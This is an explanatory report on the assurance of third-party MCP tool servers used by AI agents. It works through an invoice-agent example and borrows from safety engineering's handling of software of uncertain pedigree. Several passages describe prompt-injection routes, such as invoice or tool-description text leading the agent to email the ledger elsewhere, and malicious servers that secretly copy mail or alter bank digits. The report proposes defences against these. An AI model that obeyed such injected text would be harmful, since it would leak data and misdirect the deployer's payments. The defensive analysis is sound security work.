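# Third-party tool servers as unverified components in agent assurance arguments

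## Tool servers and assurance arguments

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the application around it carries them out. The agent acts through tools, which are functions for jobs such as searching a database, converting a file or sending an email. A tool server is a program that offers tools for an agent to call. The organisation that runs the agent (the deployer) may write some of these servers itself. It gets others from outside publishers, who release or operate them.

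The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, specifies the messages that pass between an agent's application and a tool server. Before MCP, developers wrote separate connection code for each provider and had to change it whenever the model or the tool changed (*Where Does MCP Security End?*, 2026). With a shared protocol, any compatible application can connect to any compatible server, including a new one from an unknown developer. Use has grown quickly. Model Context Protocol (2026), announcing the July release, reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. This is the project's own figure, and it counts downloads of programming libraries, not running servers.

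Deployers have to persuade someone, such as a customer, an auditor or their own board, that an agent is fit for its job. One way is to present an assurance argument, which is a structured set of claims, evidence and assumptions meant to show that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. A third-party tool server complicates this argument because the deployer is vouching for a system that includes a part it did not build and often cannot inspect.

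### One tool call, step by step

The host is the application that runs the model, connects it to tool servers and carries out its tool calls. Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code are examples. According to the Model Context Protocol architecture overview, the host creates a separate connector, called a client, for each server. Here, "host" means the application and its clients together. The specification's usual example is a weather server, and a call to it works as follows.

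1. The host connects to the server. If the server sits on the same machine, the host launches it as a child process and writes messages to its standard input, as *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes. If the server is elsewhere, the host sends requests over HTTP.

2. The host sends a `tools/list` request. For each tool the server returns a name (`get_weather`), a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. Here the only argument is a city name or zip code.

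3. The host places this material in the model's context, the text from which the model works. It first merges the lists from all connected servers into one registry, so the weather tool's description ends up beside the descriptions that every other publisher wrote.

4. The model selects a tool and writes the arguments. If the user has asked about New York, the model's output names `get_weather` with the location "New York". *VIPER-MCP* (2026) notes that the description guides both the choice of tool and the choice of arguments.

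5. The host sends the arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request, and the server's code runs.

6. The server returns a result (72°F, partly cloudy). The host adds it to the context and the model carries on.

The last step has two variants. If the call fails, the server can return an error message. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page that covers these calls, recommends that hosts pass such messages to the model so that it can correct itself. The server can also reply that it needs more input, such as the user's GitHub username, and the host then repeats the call with the answer attached. A server can therefore get text to the model even when the call fails, and it can request data that the original call did not contain.

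Whether a person sees a call before it goes out depends on the host. In its overview of the current specification, the Model Context Protocol project writes that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool. But this "must" is in lower case, and the document gives key words their defined force only when they are capitalized. The previous revision, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), used the same wording. The tools page does use capitals, but for the weaker requirement that a human SHOULD always be in the loop and able to deny a call. The maintainers also concede that the protocol cannot itself enforce these principles. To argue that a person approved a payment, a deployer therefore needs evidence of how its own host behaves, beyond the fact that it uses MCP.

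A server may change its list of tools over time. Hosts can subscribe to notices of a change, but the project describes delivery of those notices as best effort. The list may also vary with the credentials sent with the request, so a reviewer who examines a server through a test account may see a different set of tools from the one the live agent gets.

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund under the Linux Foundation. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) sign *The New MCP Roadmap* as Lead Maintainers, and a group of Core Maintainers helps decide which proposals enter each release. The current specification, dated 2026-07-28, removed the opening handshake between host and server and made every request self-contained. The next should follow on 30 March 2027, according to a November announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

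This kind of governance gives a deployer limited assurance about how a server behaves. AAIF's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) explains that a proposed change to the standard now needs matching scenarios in a conformance test suite before it becomes final. Passing conformance tests is good evidence that a server's messages have the right form, but a server could pass them all and still forward whatever it receives to someone else.

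### Local servers, remote servers, plugins and skills

A local server runs on the deployer's machine. The deployer usually installs it as a package from a marketplace, which here means any registry, directory or hub where people find and install servers. Because the files are on its disk, the deployer can read the code if it is readable, keep one version and restrict what the process may do. Many deployers will do none of this, so the server will have the same access as the user's account. *VIPER-MCP* reports that servers in real deployments often run with direct access to local files, processes and the network.

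A remote server runs on its publisher's machine, and the host reaches it over the network. Sentry, an error-monitoring software company, runs its official MCP server this way. The code is never stored on the deployer's disk, which removes one danger, but the deployer cannot read the code, and the publisher can replace it between calls without anyone installing anything. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) states that a remote server therefore needs the authentication, access control and transport security of any web application, whereas a local one sits inside the same trust boundary as the host.

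The other two terms are looser, and their use varies between hosts. A plugin is a package that extends a particular host. It may include tool servers, so one installation can add several components. A skill is a set of written instructions, with supporting files, that an agent loads when a task needs them. Some skills include scripts for the agent to run, but a skill can change what an agent does through text alone. An optional MCP extension now lets hosts find and load skills from a server, so a deployer may encounter skills and tool servers together.

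### What crosses the trust boundary

The trust boundary separates what the deployer controls from what it does not. Third-party tools send code and text into the deployer's system and take data out of it.

Third-party code enters the deployer's system when the deployer installs a local server, a plugin or a skill with scripts. According to the specification, tools "represent arbitrary code execution". The authentication study places a local server inside the host's trust boundary, which is technically accurate because the protocol puts no barrier between the server and host processes. This placement does not show that the server deserves trust, since someone other than the deployer decided what the program does on the deployer's machine.

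Every connection to a tool server, local or remote, carries text, including tool names, descriptions, schemas, results and error messages. According to *Exposed by Design*, the property that matters for security is that the agent reads descriptions as trusted context before it writes any arguments. A tool can therefore affect an agent that never calls it. Hosts must treat a server's labelled hints about its own tools as untrusted unless the server is trusted, but the description still goes to the model. Because all servers share one context, text from one can influence calls to another. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) attributes this to the context not recording which server supplied which words, and accepts that the same mixing makes multi-tool work possible.

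Each tool call sends data to the server. With a remote server, the deployer can at least list the routes by which data can reach it: the call's arguments, any answers to follow-up questions, and whatever the server can fetch with the credentials it holds. The deployer can't make such a list for an unconfined local server, because it can read files that no call mentioned and open its own network connections. Neither action would appear in a log of tool calls.

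### The parts of an assurance argument

Aviation, rail and nuclear engineers have written arguments of this kind, usually called "safety cases", for decades. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. They define a claim as a statement about some object that is either true or false, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report or a set of logs. Reasoning connects the two, and much of the skill lies in checking whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, a report that a tool returned the right answer in 500 tests is evidence about its answers, but not about whether it also kept a copy of the questions.

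Adelard, which makes software for drawing up assurance arguments, describes an assumption as a supporting proposition that has no support in the argument itself. Assumptions are legitimate, because no argument can prove everything, but they have to be stated so that readers can object to them.

Large arguments are divided into modules, self-contained parts that each cover one component or topic. Other parts of the argument rely on a module through its stated interface. The usual notation is Goal Structuring Notation, which the *GSN Community Standard* (2021) defines. Its publisher, the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, lists an explicit definition of module interfaces and a clearer account of contracts between modules among the changes in that edition.

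Contracts have an exact form in computer science, and it exposes the difficulty with third-party tools rather well. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses the standard version. Let A be the set of behaviours in which a component's environment meets the assumptions, and G the set in which the guarantees hold. A component M satisfies the contract when

beh(M) ⊆ G ∪ Aᶜ

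where beh(M) is everything M can do and Aᶜ is everything outside A. In words: each behaviour either keeps the guarantee or occurs when the environment has already broken an assumption. The paper's example is an agent that issues refunds only within an authorised limit, provided that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information.

Suppose the guarantee is that invoice data reaches only approved addresses, and the assumption is that the email server delivers only to the addresses it receives. If the server sends a copy elsewhere, the behaviour falls in Aᶜ, so the agent has satisfied its contract even though the data has leaked. A correct proof about the agent can therefore leave the deployer with no protection against what a third-party component does.

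A tool server is unverified when the assurance argument lacks adequate evidence for what it needs to be true of the server, whether or not the server itself is safe. A careful programmer may publish a harmless converter that is unverified because it has no tests, history or named author. A well-known company's server may come with extensive audits and still be unsafe because of a flaw that leaks data. Engineers in older safety-critical fields call unverified components "software of uncertain pedigree", or SOUP. Finding that a server is unverified does not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, and a year without incidents does not supply the missing evidence if nobody was in a position to notice one.

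Verification also covers only specific claims. Evidence that a server parses dates correctly does not show where it sends them. Evidence is also specific to a version and a setting. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) includes in its method a rule that evidence does not transfer from one deployment to another. The rule is strict, and a deployer on a budget will want to reuse at least some evidence from others, but it rightly places the burden on the deployer to show that the two settings are alike. Lee and colleagues raise a related problem: when an outside company maintains a language model, an update beyond the system owner's control undermines the assumption that the approved configuration stays frozen. The same reasoning applies to a remote tool server.

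### The invoice agent

A worked example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A firm runs an agent that handles supplier invoices. It reads each invoice, enters it in the accounts, prepares the payment for a manager to approve, and emails the supplier a confirmation. The firm wrote the agent's instructions and configured the host. For the rest it relies on three third-party servers:

- an email package, which the firm installed as a local server and which holds a password for the firm's mailbox;
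- an accounting service, a remote server that its publisher hosts and that stores the ledger and the payment instructions;
- a file converter, which turns scanned invoices into text. The firm found it in a marketplace, knows its publisher only by an account name, and runs it locally.

The top claim of the firm's assurance argument is that no invoice data reaches a recipient the firm has not approved and that no tool alters a payment. Altering a payment means making its payee, bank account, amount or date differ from what the invoice and the manager's approval call for.

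The firm can support part of this from its own records. It can use host settings and logs to show which tool-call arguments went to which server, and that the agent prepared no payment without an approval step. But for each server, the assurance argument also needs a statement that the firm's records cannot supply.

| Server | What the firm can examine | Statement the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
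| Email package (local) | The installed files; the calls the host makes | It delivers each message to the addresses in the call and to no others, and uses the mailbox password for nothing else |
| Accounting service (remote) | The calls and results; the publisher's contract and documents | It discloses invoice data only to recipients the firm has approved, and stores each payment as the host submitted it |
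| File converter (local, from a marketplace) | The installed files; a sample of its output against the original scans | It sends the invoice nowhere, and returns the text that is on the page with nothing changed or added |

The accounting publisher is itself a recipient, so the first half of the top claim can be true only if the firm has approved the publisher and any subcontractors it uses. The publishers of the converter and the email package do not need to receive invoices, so the firm can set a stricter requirement that nothing goes back to them.

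A tool such as the converter could alter a payment without connecting to the payment system. Suppose it returns an invoice with two digits of the supplier's bank account number changed. The agent copies the number exactly, the accounting service stores it unchanged, and the manager approves a payment whose amount and supplier name are both correct. Every message fits its schema, because a schema can constrain the form of the text but cannot verify that it matches the scan. The claim fails whether the cause is malice or bad character recognition.

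One more statement covers the servers together, namely that text from one server does not lead the agent to misuse another. An invoice or a tool description might contain an instruction to email the ledger to a new address. If the agent followed it, the email package would deliver the message exactly as its own statement requires.

On the day of installation all of these statements are assumptions. The firm can look for evidence and turn some of them into supported claims. It can also limit a server from outside, for instance by blocking the converter's access to the network, so that the argument no longer depends on how the server behaves in that respect. Or it can accept the risk, and should then record who made the decision. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which sets out an assurance case for agreements that agents make, marks the lowest claims to show where someone has assigned responsibility,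 mitigated a risk or accepted it. If a payment provider later changes its access policy, a reader can use these marks to trace the branches of the argument that depend on the old one. The invoice firm would want to do the same for a new version of its converter, but it can only do so if it learns of the new version.

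## Software of uncertain pedigree in safety engineering

Engineers who built control systems for factories, aircraft and hospital equipment faced the invoice firm's problem long before AI agents existed. They had to argue that a whole system was safe even though it contained operating systems, compilers and databases that other people had written. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a study of how to do this. *Justifying the use of software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP)*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Froome, summarises the study for other engineers. The study gives its authors' opinions and not necessarily HSE policy, but according to Adelard, where they worked, HSE offered it as "an illustration of a principled approach".

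The study's examples of SOUP range from graphics libraries and compilers to database engines and complete industrial controllers. A local tool server fits easily among them, but a remote one fits less well because each example is something the user possesses.

Bishop and his co-authors see good reasons to use SOUP. It can cut development costs, and some systems could not be built in a practicable time without it. A product with many users may also become very reliable, since users report faults and the developers fix them. That reliability is hard to demonstrate for a particular product, however. SOUP usually comes as a black box with little design documentation, and it often has extra functions that could compromise the system around it. The invoice firm's email package might, for example, include a message-deletion tool that the firm never asked for.

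### Evidence profiles

For each component, the study recommends an "evidence profile", a summary of the existing evidence. The profile may include test results, analysis of the product and of the process that produced it, experience from earlier uses, and assessments by a trusted third party such as a certification body. It can also record the product's stability, size and length of time in use.

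Tests and field experience are black-box evidence, which an assessor can gather without looking inside the component, while source code analysis is white-box evidence. According to the study, black-box evidence will be adequate in many cases, but the rigour of the evidence has to rise with the safety integrity level (SIL), the grade of reliability that a safety function needs. At the higher levels, an assessor may consider some evidence, such as source code analysis, essential.

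The profile of the firm's file converter would be short. The firm can test the converter on scanned invoices whose contents it knows, and may be able to read the installed files. The marketplace may show a download count and some reported problems. Probably nobody has certified the converter. The accounting service would have a very different profile, with no code to read but perhaps an auditor's report and many existing customers.

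Each kind of evidence has known weaknesses. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, point out that tests may not trigger every possible output, reviews are subjective and can reveal errors only in documented material, and field experience may come from a different environment. They therefore expect developers to combine several kinds. Engineers can analyse open-source code, but they often lack evidence about how it was developed. Albertella (2023), in *Engineering safety-critical systems with open-source software*, explains that safety engineers have treated such software as problematic because open-source projects do not typically apply formal engineering processes.

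Filling the gaps takes a lot of work. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2003) describe a programme to qualify existing software for a new safety application. It included reviewing the operating history and past problems, evaluating the design documents and supporting tools, analysing which parts were critical, stress testing the software, and examining its code without running it (static analysis). Few deployers would do this for a free converter. According to the HSE study, extra evidence can be expensive compared with building a component to the relevant standards from the start, and the study lists "no SOUP at all" among the options.

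### Defences, and the DUST-EXPERT example

Gathering evidence is one way to justify a component. Another is to design the system so that the component's failure does limited harm. The study asks designers to identify the dangerous failures of each component and to consider the following defences:

- partitioning, which isolates the SOUP physically or functionally;
- wrappers, which are interfaces that restrict the features the rest of the system can use;
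- diversity, in which different SOUP products do the same job;
- safety and credibility checks on the results;
- external checks and interlocks, which limit the consequences of a failure from outside;
- dynamic checks, such as a watchdog that notices when a program has locked up.

Designers can leave out defences against a dangerous failure if the evidence shows that the failure is improbable enough. They have to compare the cost of a defence with the cost of obtaining the evidence and keeping it current over the system's lifetime.

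The study's worked example is DUST-EXPERT, a program Adelard developed for HSE that advises on safety measures for industrial plant handling explosive dusts, including the size of explosion relief vents. A wrong number could leave a plant with too small a vent. The developers had to meet SIL 2, which here meant a probability of a dangerous result between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 per consultation.

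DUST-EXPERT ran on Microsoft Windows, and its developers used several bought-in programming and testing tools. The evidence profiles of these products consisted mainly of a large user base and the supplier's track record, with fault histories for two of them. The developers added a defence for each dangerous failure. The study's table includes these:

| Component | Dangerous failure | Defence |
|---|---|---|
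| Prolog system (used for the calculation rules) | Produces faulty code | Static analysis, acceptance tests and statistical tests |
| Microsoft Visual Test | Fails to detect a failure during testing | Manual tests on another version of Windows, and tests by HSE |
| Microsoft Windows | Fails to display results or access files | The user can see a crash or freeze |

Clement, Cottam and colleagues describe the statistical testing of DUST-EXPERT in *The Development of a Commercial “Shrink-Wrapped Application” to Safety Integrity Level 2*. The team generated random calculations, weighted towards the kinds users run most often, and compared the program's answers with those of an "oracle", an executable version of the formal specification. They ran the oracle on a different processor and operating system so that a fault in one platform would be unlikely to affect both sets of answers. By their calculation,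 3,500 successful tests would give 95% confidence that the program met its target. They ran 3,800 tests, and every answer matched the oracle's.

These tests covered the whole installed system, including Windows, so they gave some assurance about software that the team could not inspect. But the results applied only to the environment in which the team ran the tests. Moving to a different version of Windows meant, at a minimum, rerunning every test case. A target ten times stricter would need about ten times as many tests. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

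At the end of testing, the team knew of 31 faults and considered only one remotely relevant to safety. It let a user bypass the password protection on parts of the database, a kind of flaw that thousands of correct calculations would not rule out.

### What past use can show

For most tool servers, past use is the most plentiful evidence, even if it takes the form of a download count. The HSE study includes a formula for how much reliability a deployer can infer from it:

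MTTF(t) ≥ e·t / (N·d)

MTTF is the mean time to failure. On the right, t is the total time that all users together have run the software, N is the number of faults it contained at release, d is the number of times a fault causes a failure before someone fixes it, and e is the constant 2.718.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derive the formula as follows. Suppose that a fault causes failures at an average rate of λ per year, and that the developers remove it after its first failure. The probability that it is still present after t years of use is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate from then on is therefore

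λ·e^(−λt)

A fault with a high λ will probably have appeared and been fixed already. A fault with a low λ may well still be there, but it rarely causes a failure. Differentiating the expression puts the worst case between these, at λ = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(e·t). No fault can be expected to contribute more than this, so N faults together can contribute at most N/(e·t), and the mean time to failure is at least e·t/N. If the developers need d failures to diagnose each fault, this lower bound on the mean time is d times lower.

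If a converter has 1,000 years of accumulated use and had 10 faults at release, each fixed after one failure, its mean time to failure is at least 2.718 × 1,000 / 10, or about 272 years. If each fault causes ten failures before the publisher fixes it, this lower bound drops to about 27 years.

If the publisher then adds new functions that introduce 3 new faults, those faults alone limit the bound to 2.718 × 20 / 3, or about 18 years, after 20 years of accumulated use of the new version. The original faults lower it slightly further, to about 17. The new version would need roughly 720 years of accumulated use before the bound returned to 272 years. With 1,000 copies in constant operation, that would take almost nine months, and many publishers will have added something else by then. The HSE study concludes that the reliability of a continuously changing product does not grow overall and may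 decline in the long term.

This is a bound on an average, so an individual product can do worse. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) gives the example of a single fault with the worst possible rate. There is a 37% chance that the fault is still present and will cause a failure once every t years on average, and a 63% chance that it is gone. For most realistic systems, though, Bishop and Bloomfield expect the bound to be too pessimistic, by a factor of less than ten. When they compared it with data from an experiment on a set of programs with 31 faults, most observed times to failure were better than the bound. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, derives a less pessimistic version.

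The formula also needs a value for N, which nobody can observe directly. An assessor can estimate it from the number of lines of code (DUST-EXPERT had slightly under one known fault per thousand lines), but the user of a remote server does not know how long the program is.

### Ye and Kelly's contract for bought-in components

An evidence profile describes a component in general, so the deployer also has to work out what its own system needs from the component. *Contract-Based Justification for COTS Component within Safety-Critical Applications* (Ye and Kelly, 2004) sets out a method for doing this with commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) components. The method uses a "safety case contract", a table that lists what the application requires of the component in one half and what the evidence about the component can support in the other. Each entry has three parts: a claim (usually that a certain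 failure will not occur), a level of assurance from 1 to 4, and the context in which the claim holds.

The developers fill in the application's half first, before they choose a product. They identify the hazards of the whole system and the ways in which a component of this type could fail. Next they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to each hazard. From the tree they can see whether a component failure would cause the hazard alone or only together with other failures. Ye and Kelly call this the degree of protection, and combine it with the severity of the hazard in a matrix:

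| Severity of the system hazard | Protection 0 | Protection 1 | Protection 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Critical | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Marginal | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Protection 0 means a single point of failure. The numbers in the cells are levels of criticality, with 4 the highest, and the contract requires assurance at the same level.

Ye and Kelly's example is a commercial database inside a prototype system that advises engineers whether a military aircraft may fly with a broken part. If the system understated the risk, an aircraft could crash, so the hazard is catastrophic. Any dangerous failure of the database could cause this hazard by itself, so each gets level 4. They decided against counting the engineers' manual procedures as protection because the printed lists covered only single faults and nobody could realistically check such complex calculations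 by hand. The invoice firm should be equally careful about counting its manager's approval as protection, because that approval would not catch a changed account number.

Once they have a candidate product, the developers fill in the second half of the table and compare the two halves, starting with the context. If the assumptions seriously conflict, the developers should reject the component. Even when the contexts fit, the evidence will often support less than the application needs. The developers can then ask the supplier for more evidence or pay for an independent evaluation. They can also narrow the claim, since the same evidence gives stronger support to "this failure will not occur in configuration Y" than to "this failure will never occur".

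If a gap remains, the application has to handle it. In the database example, the application needs level 4 assurance that the database will not fail to retrieve an entry, but the evidence about the product reaches only level 2. The developers add a function that detects and handles the failure, and they support the claim about that function to level 4. The developers can keep the database because most of the argument now depends on a function they built themselves. The contract also records what to check again when the supplier releases a new version.

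### The email package with and without an outside check

The invoice firm can apply the matrix to a failure in which its email package sends a copy of a message to an address not in the tool call. Ye and Kelly designed their severity scale for physical hazards, so the firm has to decide what the categories mean for data. Suppose it rates a leak of suppliers' invoices and bank details as critical.

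Without an outside check, the package can cause the leak by itself, so protection is 0 and the matrix gives level 3. The firm would then need strong evidence about a program from a supplier it doesn't know.

Suppose instead that all outgoing mail passes through a gateway that the firm controls and that releases a message only if every recipient is on an approved list. A message now leaks to an outsider only if the package adds the outsider's address and the gateway fails to block the message. Protection rises to 1 and the requirement on the package drops to level 2.

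If the host checks the addresses in the tool call, the check gives no protection, because the package can add a recipient after the call. A check at the gateway also fails if the package can open its own connection to the internet, so the firm has to block every other route. The package also holds the mailbox password, so the rule on recipients must apply to everything sent from that account, whichever program submits it. A general list of approved addresses would not stop the package from sending one supplier's invoice to another supplier, so the gateway needs to know which recipients belong to which invoice.

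As in the database example, the firm now has to support a strong claim about the check. This is much easier because the firm chose the gateway's settings, can test it by trying to send messages to forbidden addresses, and decides when the software changes. The firm could lower the requirement on the package to level 1 by adding a second barrier, such as a person who reviews every message to a new address. But if the reviewer only consults the same approved list, one wrong entry would defeat both barriers, so the firm should count them as one.

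### SOUP in medical devices

Makers of medical devices have to deal with "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) under IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software. The standard has three safety classes, from A to C, and a failure of class C software could cause death or serious injury. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, an account from a radiotherapy unit, explains that the standard requires risk management of SOUP in proportion to the hazard it presents. IEC's *Amendment 1*, which dates the first edition to 2006, adds requirements for older software.

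Much of this work is record-keeping. Team Consulting's *Using Software of Unknown Provenance (SOUP) in medical devices* lists the details to record for each item as its title, manufacturer and a unique designator such as a version number. The device maker, which is legally responsible for the device, must also record what the item must do and how well it must perform. According to a table of the standard's clauses from OpenRegulatory, a publisher of document templates, makers of class B and C software must also evaluate the published lists of known anomalies in the SOUP. MedDeviceGuide's guide adds that after an update the maker should assess the effect on the device, verify again that the item meets its requirements, and revise the risk documents if new risks appear.

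A deployer could adopt most of this with little effort but would soon find gaps. The firm has only an account name to enter as the converter's manufacturer, and the version number a remote server reports does not guarantee that the code behind it stays the same. The lack of a published anomaly list may mean that the converter has no defects or that nobody is looking for them. The firm would also have to write some unusual requirements, such as that the converter must not use the network, because an ordinary specification covers only the text it should return.

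Something similar may happen with language models themselves. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that many open-source models would count as SOUP in a medical device, and that their developers would need to supply more documentation before a device maker could estimate the risks.

### What carries over to tool servers

The documentation habits carry over well, and so does the HSE study's advice on managing SOUP over time. The study recommends using few components and suppliers, watching their fault histories, and trying new or updated components in less critical applications first. A firm could run each new version of the converter on old invoices for a month before it handles live payments.

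The reliability bound is much less useful, because it depends on assumptions that a third-party server can easily break. Bishop and Bloomfield assume that the failure rate of each fault stays constant, which requires a stable pattern of inputs. They also assume that users notice failures and that developers correct them. These assumptions are reasonable for a converter that misreads smudged digits, provided the version stays fixed and someone checks the results against the scans.

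Deliberate behaviour is different. Suppose that a publisher writes an email package that starts to copy messages on a date six months after release. Until then the failure rate is zero, and afterwards the fault affects every message. Use before that date, however extensive, gives the firm no evidence about what happens after it. The publisher could also target a single company, in which case other users' good experience would be accurate but irrelevant to that company. Since a secret copy produces no error message, d has no upper limit, so the guaranteed time to failure can fall to zero. Even if someone notices the copying, the publisher who introduced the fault is also the one expected to fix it.

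The HSE study lists security as a safety property, and DUST-EXPERT had access controls to protect its databases from unauthorised changes. But the bought-in components in the example fail only by accident. The defence against a failure of Windows was that the user would see a crash or freeze, whereas an attacker who uses a server to steal data has every reason to keep it working normally.

Ye and Kelly's contract applies better to tool servers, since it begins with what the application needs and makes no assumption about why a component fails. Its weak point is the fault tree. The failure types they use are a missing or unwanted service, a service that comes too early or too late, and a wrong value. In a conventional system, developers can trace the effects of a wrong database value through the parts of the program that use it, but text from the converter can steer the agent towards any of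 its tools. A complete fault tree would therefore need a branch from the converter's output to the email package, the accounting service and everything else connected to the host.

The same problem affects the count of protections. If the firm's check on recipients is a line in the agent's instructions ("send mail only to approved suppliers"), text from the converter might lead the agent both to send the message and to ignore the check, so protection remains 0. Such text cannot override a gateway that uses ordinary code to compare addresses with a list. This is a good reason to count as protection only checks that do not depend on the model's judgement.

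The architectural defences depend least on the publisher's honesty. If the firm cuts the converter off from the network, and from any other program that could pass data on, the converter can't send invoices to its publisher, by accident or by design. Recent sandboxes for agents, such as AgentBound and CaMeL, also aim for safety without trust in the tool. A wrapper can replace the publisher's tool description with the firm's own and accept only the fields the firm needs. A field that accepts only digits can't hold a written instruction to the agent, although a field for the supplier's name still might.

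To detect altered payments, the firm can compare the account number on each invoice with the one on file for that supplier. This catches both misread digits and deliberate substitutions. The firm could also run a second converter from a different publisher and stop whenever the two disagree, but this would miss a malicious instruction in the invoice, because two uncompromised converters would both transcribe it correctly. An interlock at the bank that holds the first payment to any new account would work even if the agent had been completely misled. A watchdog would help little here, since a server can leak data and still respond on time.

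These defences still need stronger evidence against an attacker than against accidents. A random fault is unlikely to hit the one network route that an administrator forgot to close, but an attacker will search for it. The firm therefore has to test its partition by trying to break out of it, a kind of test that the DUST-EXPERT engineers did not need for their compiler.

The accounting service is harder to contain because it needs the invoice data and runs on its publisher's machines, where the firm can't partition anything. A wrapper can reduce the data the firm sends, and the bank's interlock can catch some altered payments, but the firm has to rely on the publisher's documents and audits for the claim that the publisher shows the ledger to nobody else. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, which introduces guidance for British defence projects, call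 this kind of gap an "assurance deficit". They regard such deficits as almost inevitable, and accept one as justified if the cost of closing it would be disproportionate to the benefit. The developers must still identify the deficit, give the justification, and show that they have looked for evidence against their argument. For the invoice firm, that would include searching for past breaches at the accounting company before accepting the remaining uncertainty.

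## What an MCP server says about its own tools

The easiest evidence to get about a third-party tool is the publisher's own account of it. This consists of the description that the model reads and, on some servers, tool annotations, which are labelled hints that the host's code can act on. The invoice firm gets both from its three servers as soon as it connects, and has to decide how much its assurance argument can rely on them.

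### Four hints and their defaults

Annotations entered the MCP specification in March 2025. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, explain how they work. Apart from a display title, there are four hints, each either true or false:

| Hint | Question it answers | Value if the publisher leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | false |
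| `destructiveHint` | If the tool changes something, could it destroy what was there? | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | false |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with an open-ended range of outside parties? | true |

The defaults are cautious. If a tool has no annotations, the host should assume that it makes changes, possibly destructive ones, is unsafe to call twice, and interacts with external systems. Many servers have no annotations, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

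The hints cover less than their names suggest. `readOnlyHint` concerns changes to the environment, so a converter that sent its publisher a copy of every invoice might still qualify as read-only. `openWorldHint` is closer to the firm's concern, but Hungerford and her co-authors point out that "external" can mean outside the company's network or merely outside the machine, depending on where the server runs. No hint covers whether a result is correct, so even accurate annotations would not help the firm detect a misread account number.

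### The dispute over untrusted hints

The rule that hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server was a compromise. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote that the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but he wondered what a host could do with a flag it knew to be untrustworthy. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the display title, though he was more concerned about the ones that describe how a tool operates. The annotations stayed in the specification, which describes them all as hints and lets each host decide how much weight to give them.

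The defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. All four are set to the most cautious value, so a host that follows them already treats an unmarked tool as destructive, and marking it destructive changes nothing. Only annotations that mark a tool as safe can change the host's behaviour, and a dishonest publisher would falsify those.

However, some hosts do not follow the defaults. If a host normally approves unlabelled tools without asking, an honest warning from an unknown publisher could lead it to show a confirmation dialog it would otherwise skip. A false warning adds little more than a click for the user. A host can therefore reasonably accept warnings from any server, but accept claims that a tool is safe only when there is another reason to trust the publisher.

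The rule also depends on how a host determines whether a server is trusted. According to Hungerford and colleagues, most hosts treat every installed server as trusted. On that basis, the invoice firm's converter became trusted when someone installed it.

### Is it a hint or a contract?

By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. One, written by people at GitHub and OpenAI, would label the trustworthiness and sensitivity of data. Another would add a wider set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The other three would each add a single hint (`unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`).

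Hungerford and her co-authors suggested some questions for judging such proposals. One is what a host would do differently if the annotation existed. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, had raised this about an early draft of the governance proposal because he could not see how it would change a host's behaviour. Another question is whether a private metadata field would be enough, as it may be when one organisation runs both the host and the server.

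For an assurance argument, the most important question about a proposed annotation is whether it is meant as a hint, which informs a decision, or a contract, which enforces one. An annotation that is valuable only when it is true is meant as a contract, and the post recommends putting contracts in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime instead.

Suppose the invoice firm wants the agent to look up old payments but not create new ones. It could rely on the accounting publisher's read-only label for the lookup tool, or it could connect with a credential that the accounting service accepts only for reading. The credential would enforce the restriction even if the label were wrong, although the firm would still depend on the service to check credentials properly. For the converter, the equivalent safeguard is a block on network access.

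Hosts commonly use `readOnlyHint` to skip a confirmation dialog, which is safe only if the hint is true. If a host uses it only to sort tools in a menu, a false hint is harmless. Whether an annotation works as a hint or as a contract therefore depends partly on what the host does with it, so a deployer needs to check its host's settings as well as the server's labels.

In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol index of proposals listed none of the five as accepted or final. The project set up a Tool Annotations Interest Group in April, but the group's charter allows it only to make recommendations. At that point the trust-and-sensitivity and governance proposals were both still drafts. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for the July 2026 specification includes no change to annotations. Hosts therefore still have the four behavioural hints of March 2025.

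### Where hints are useful

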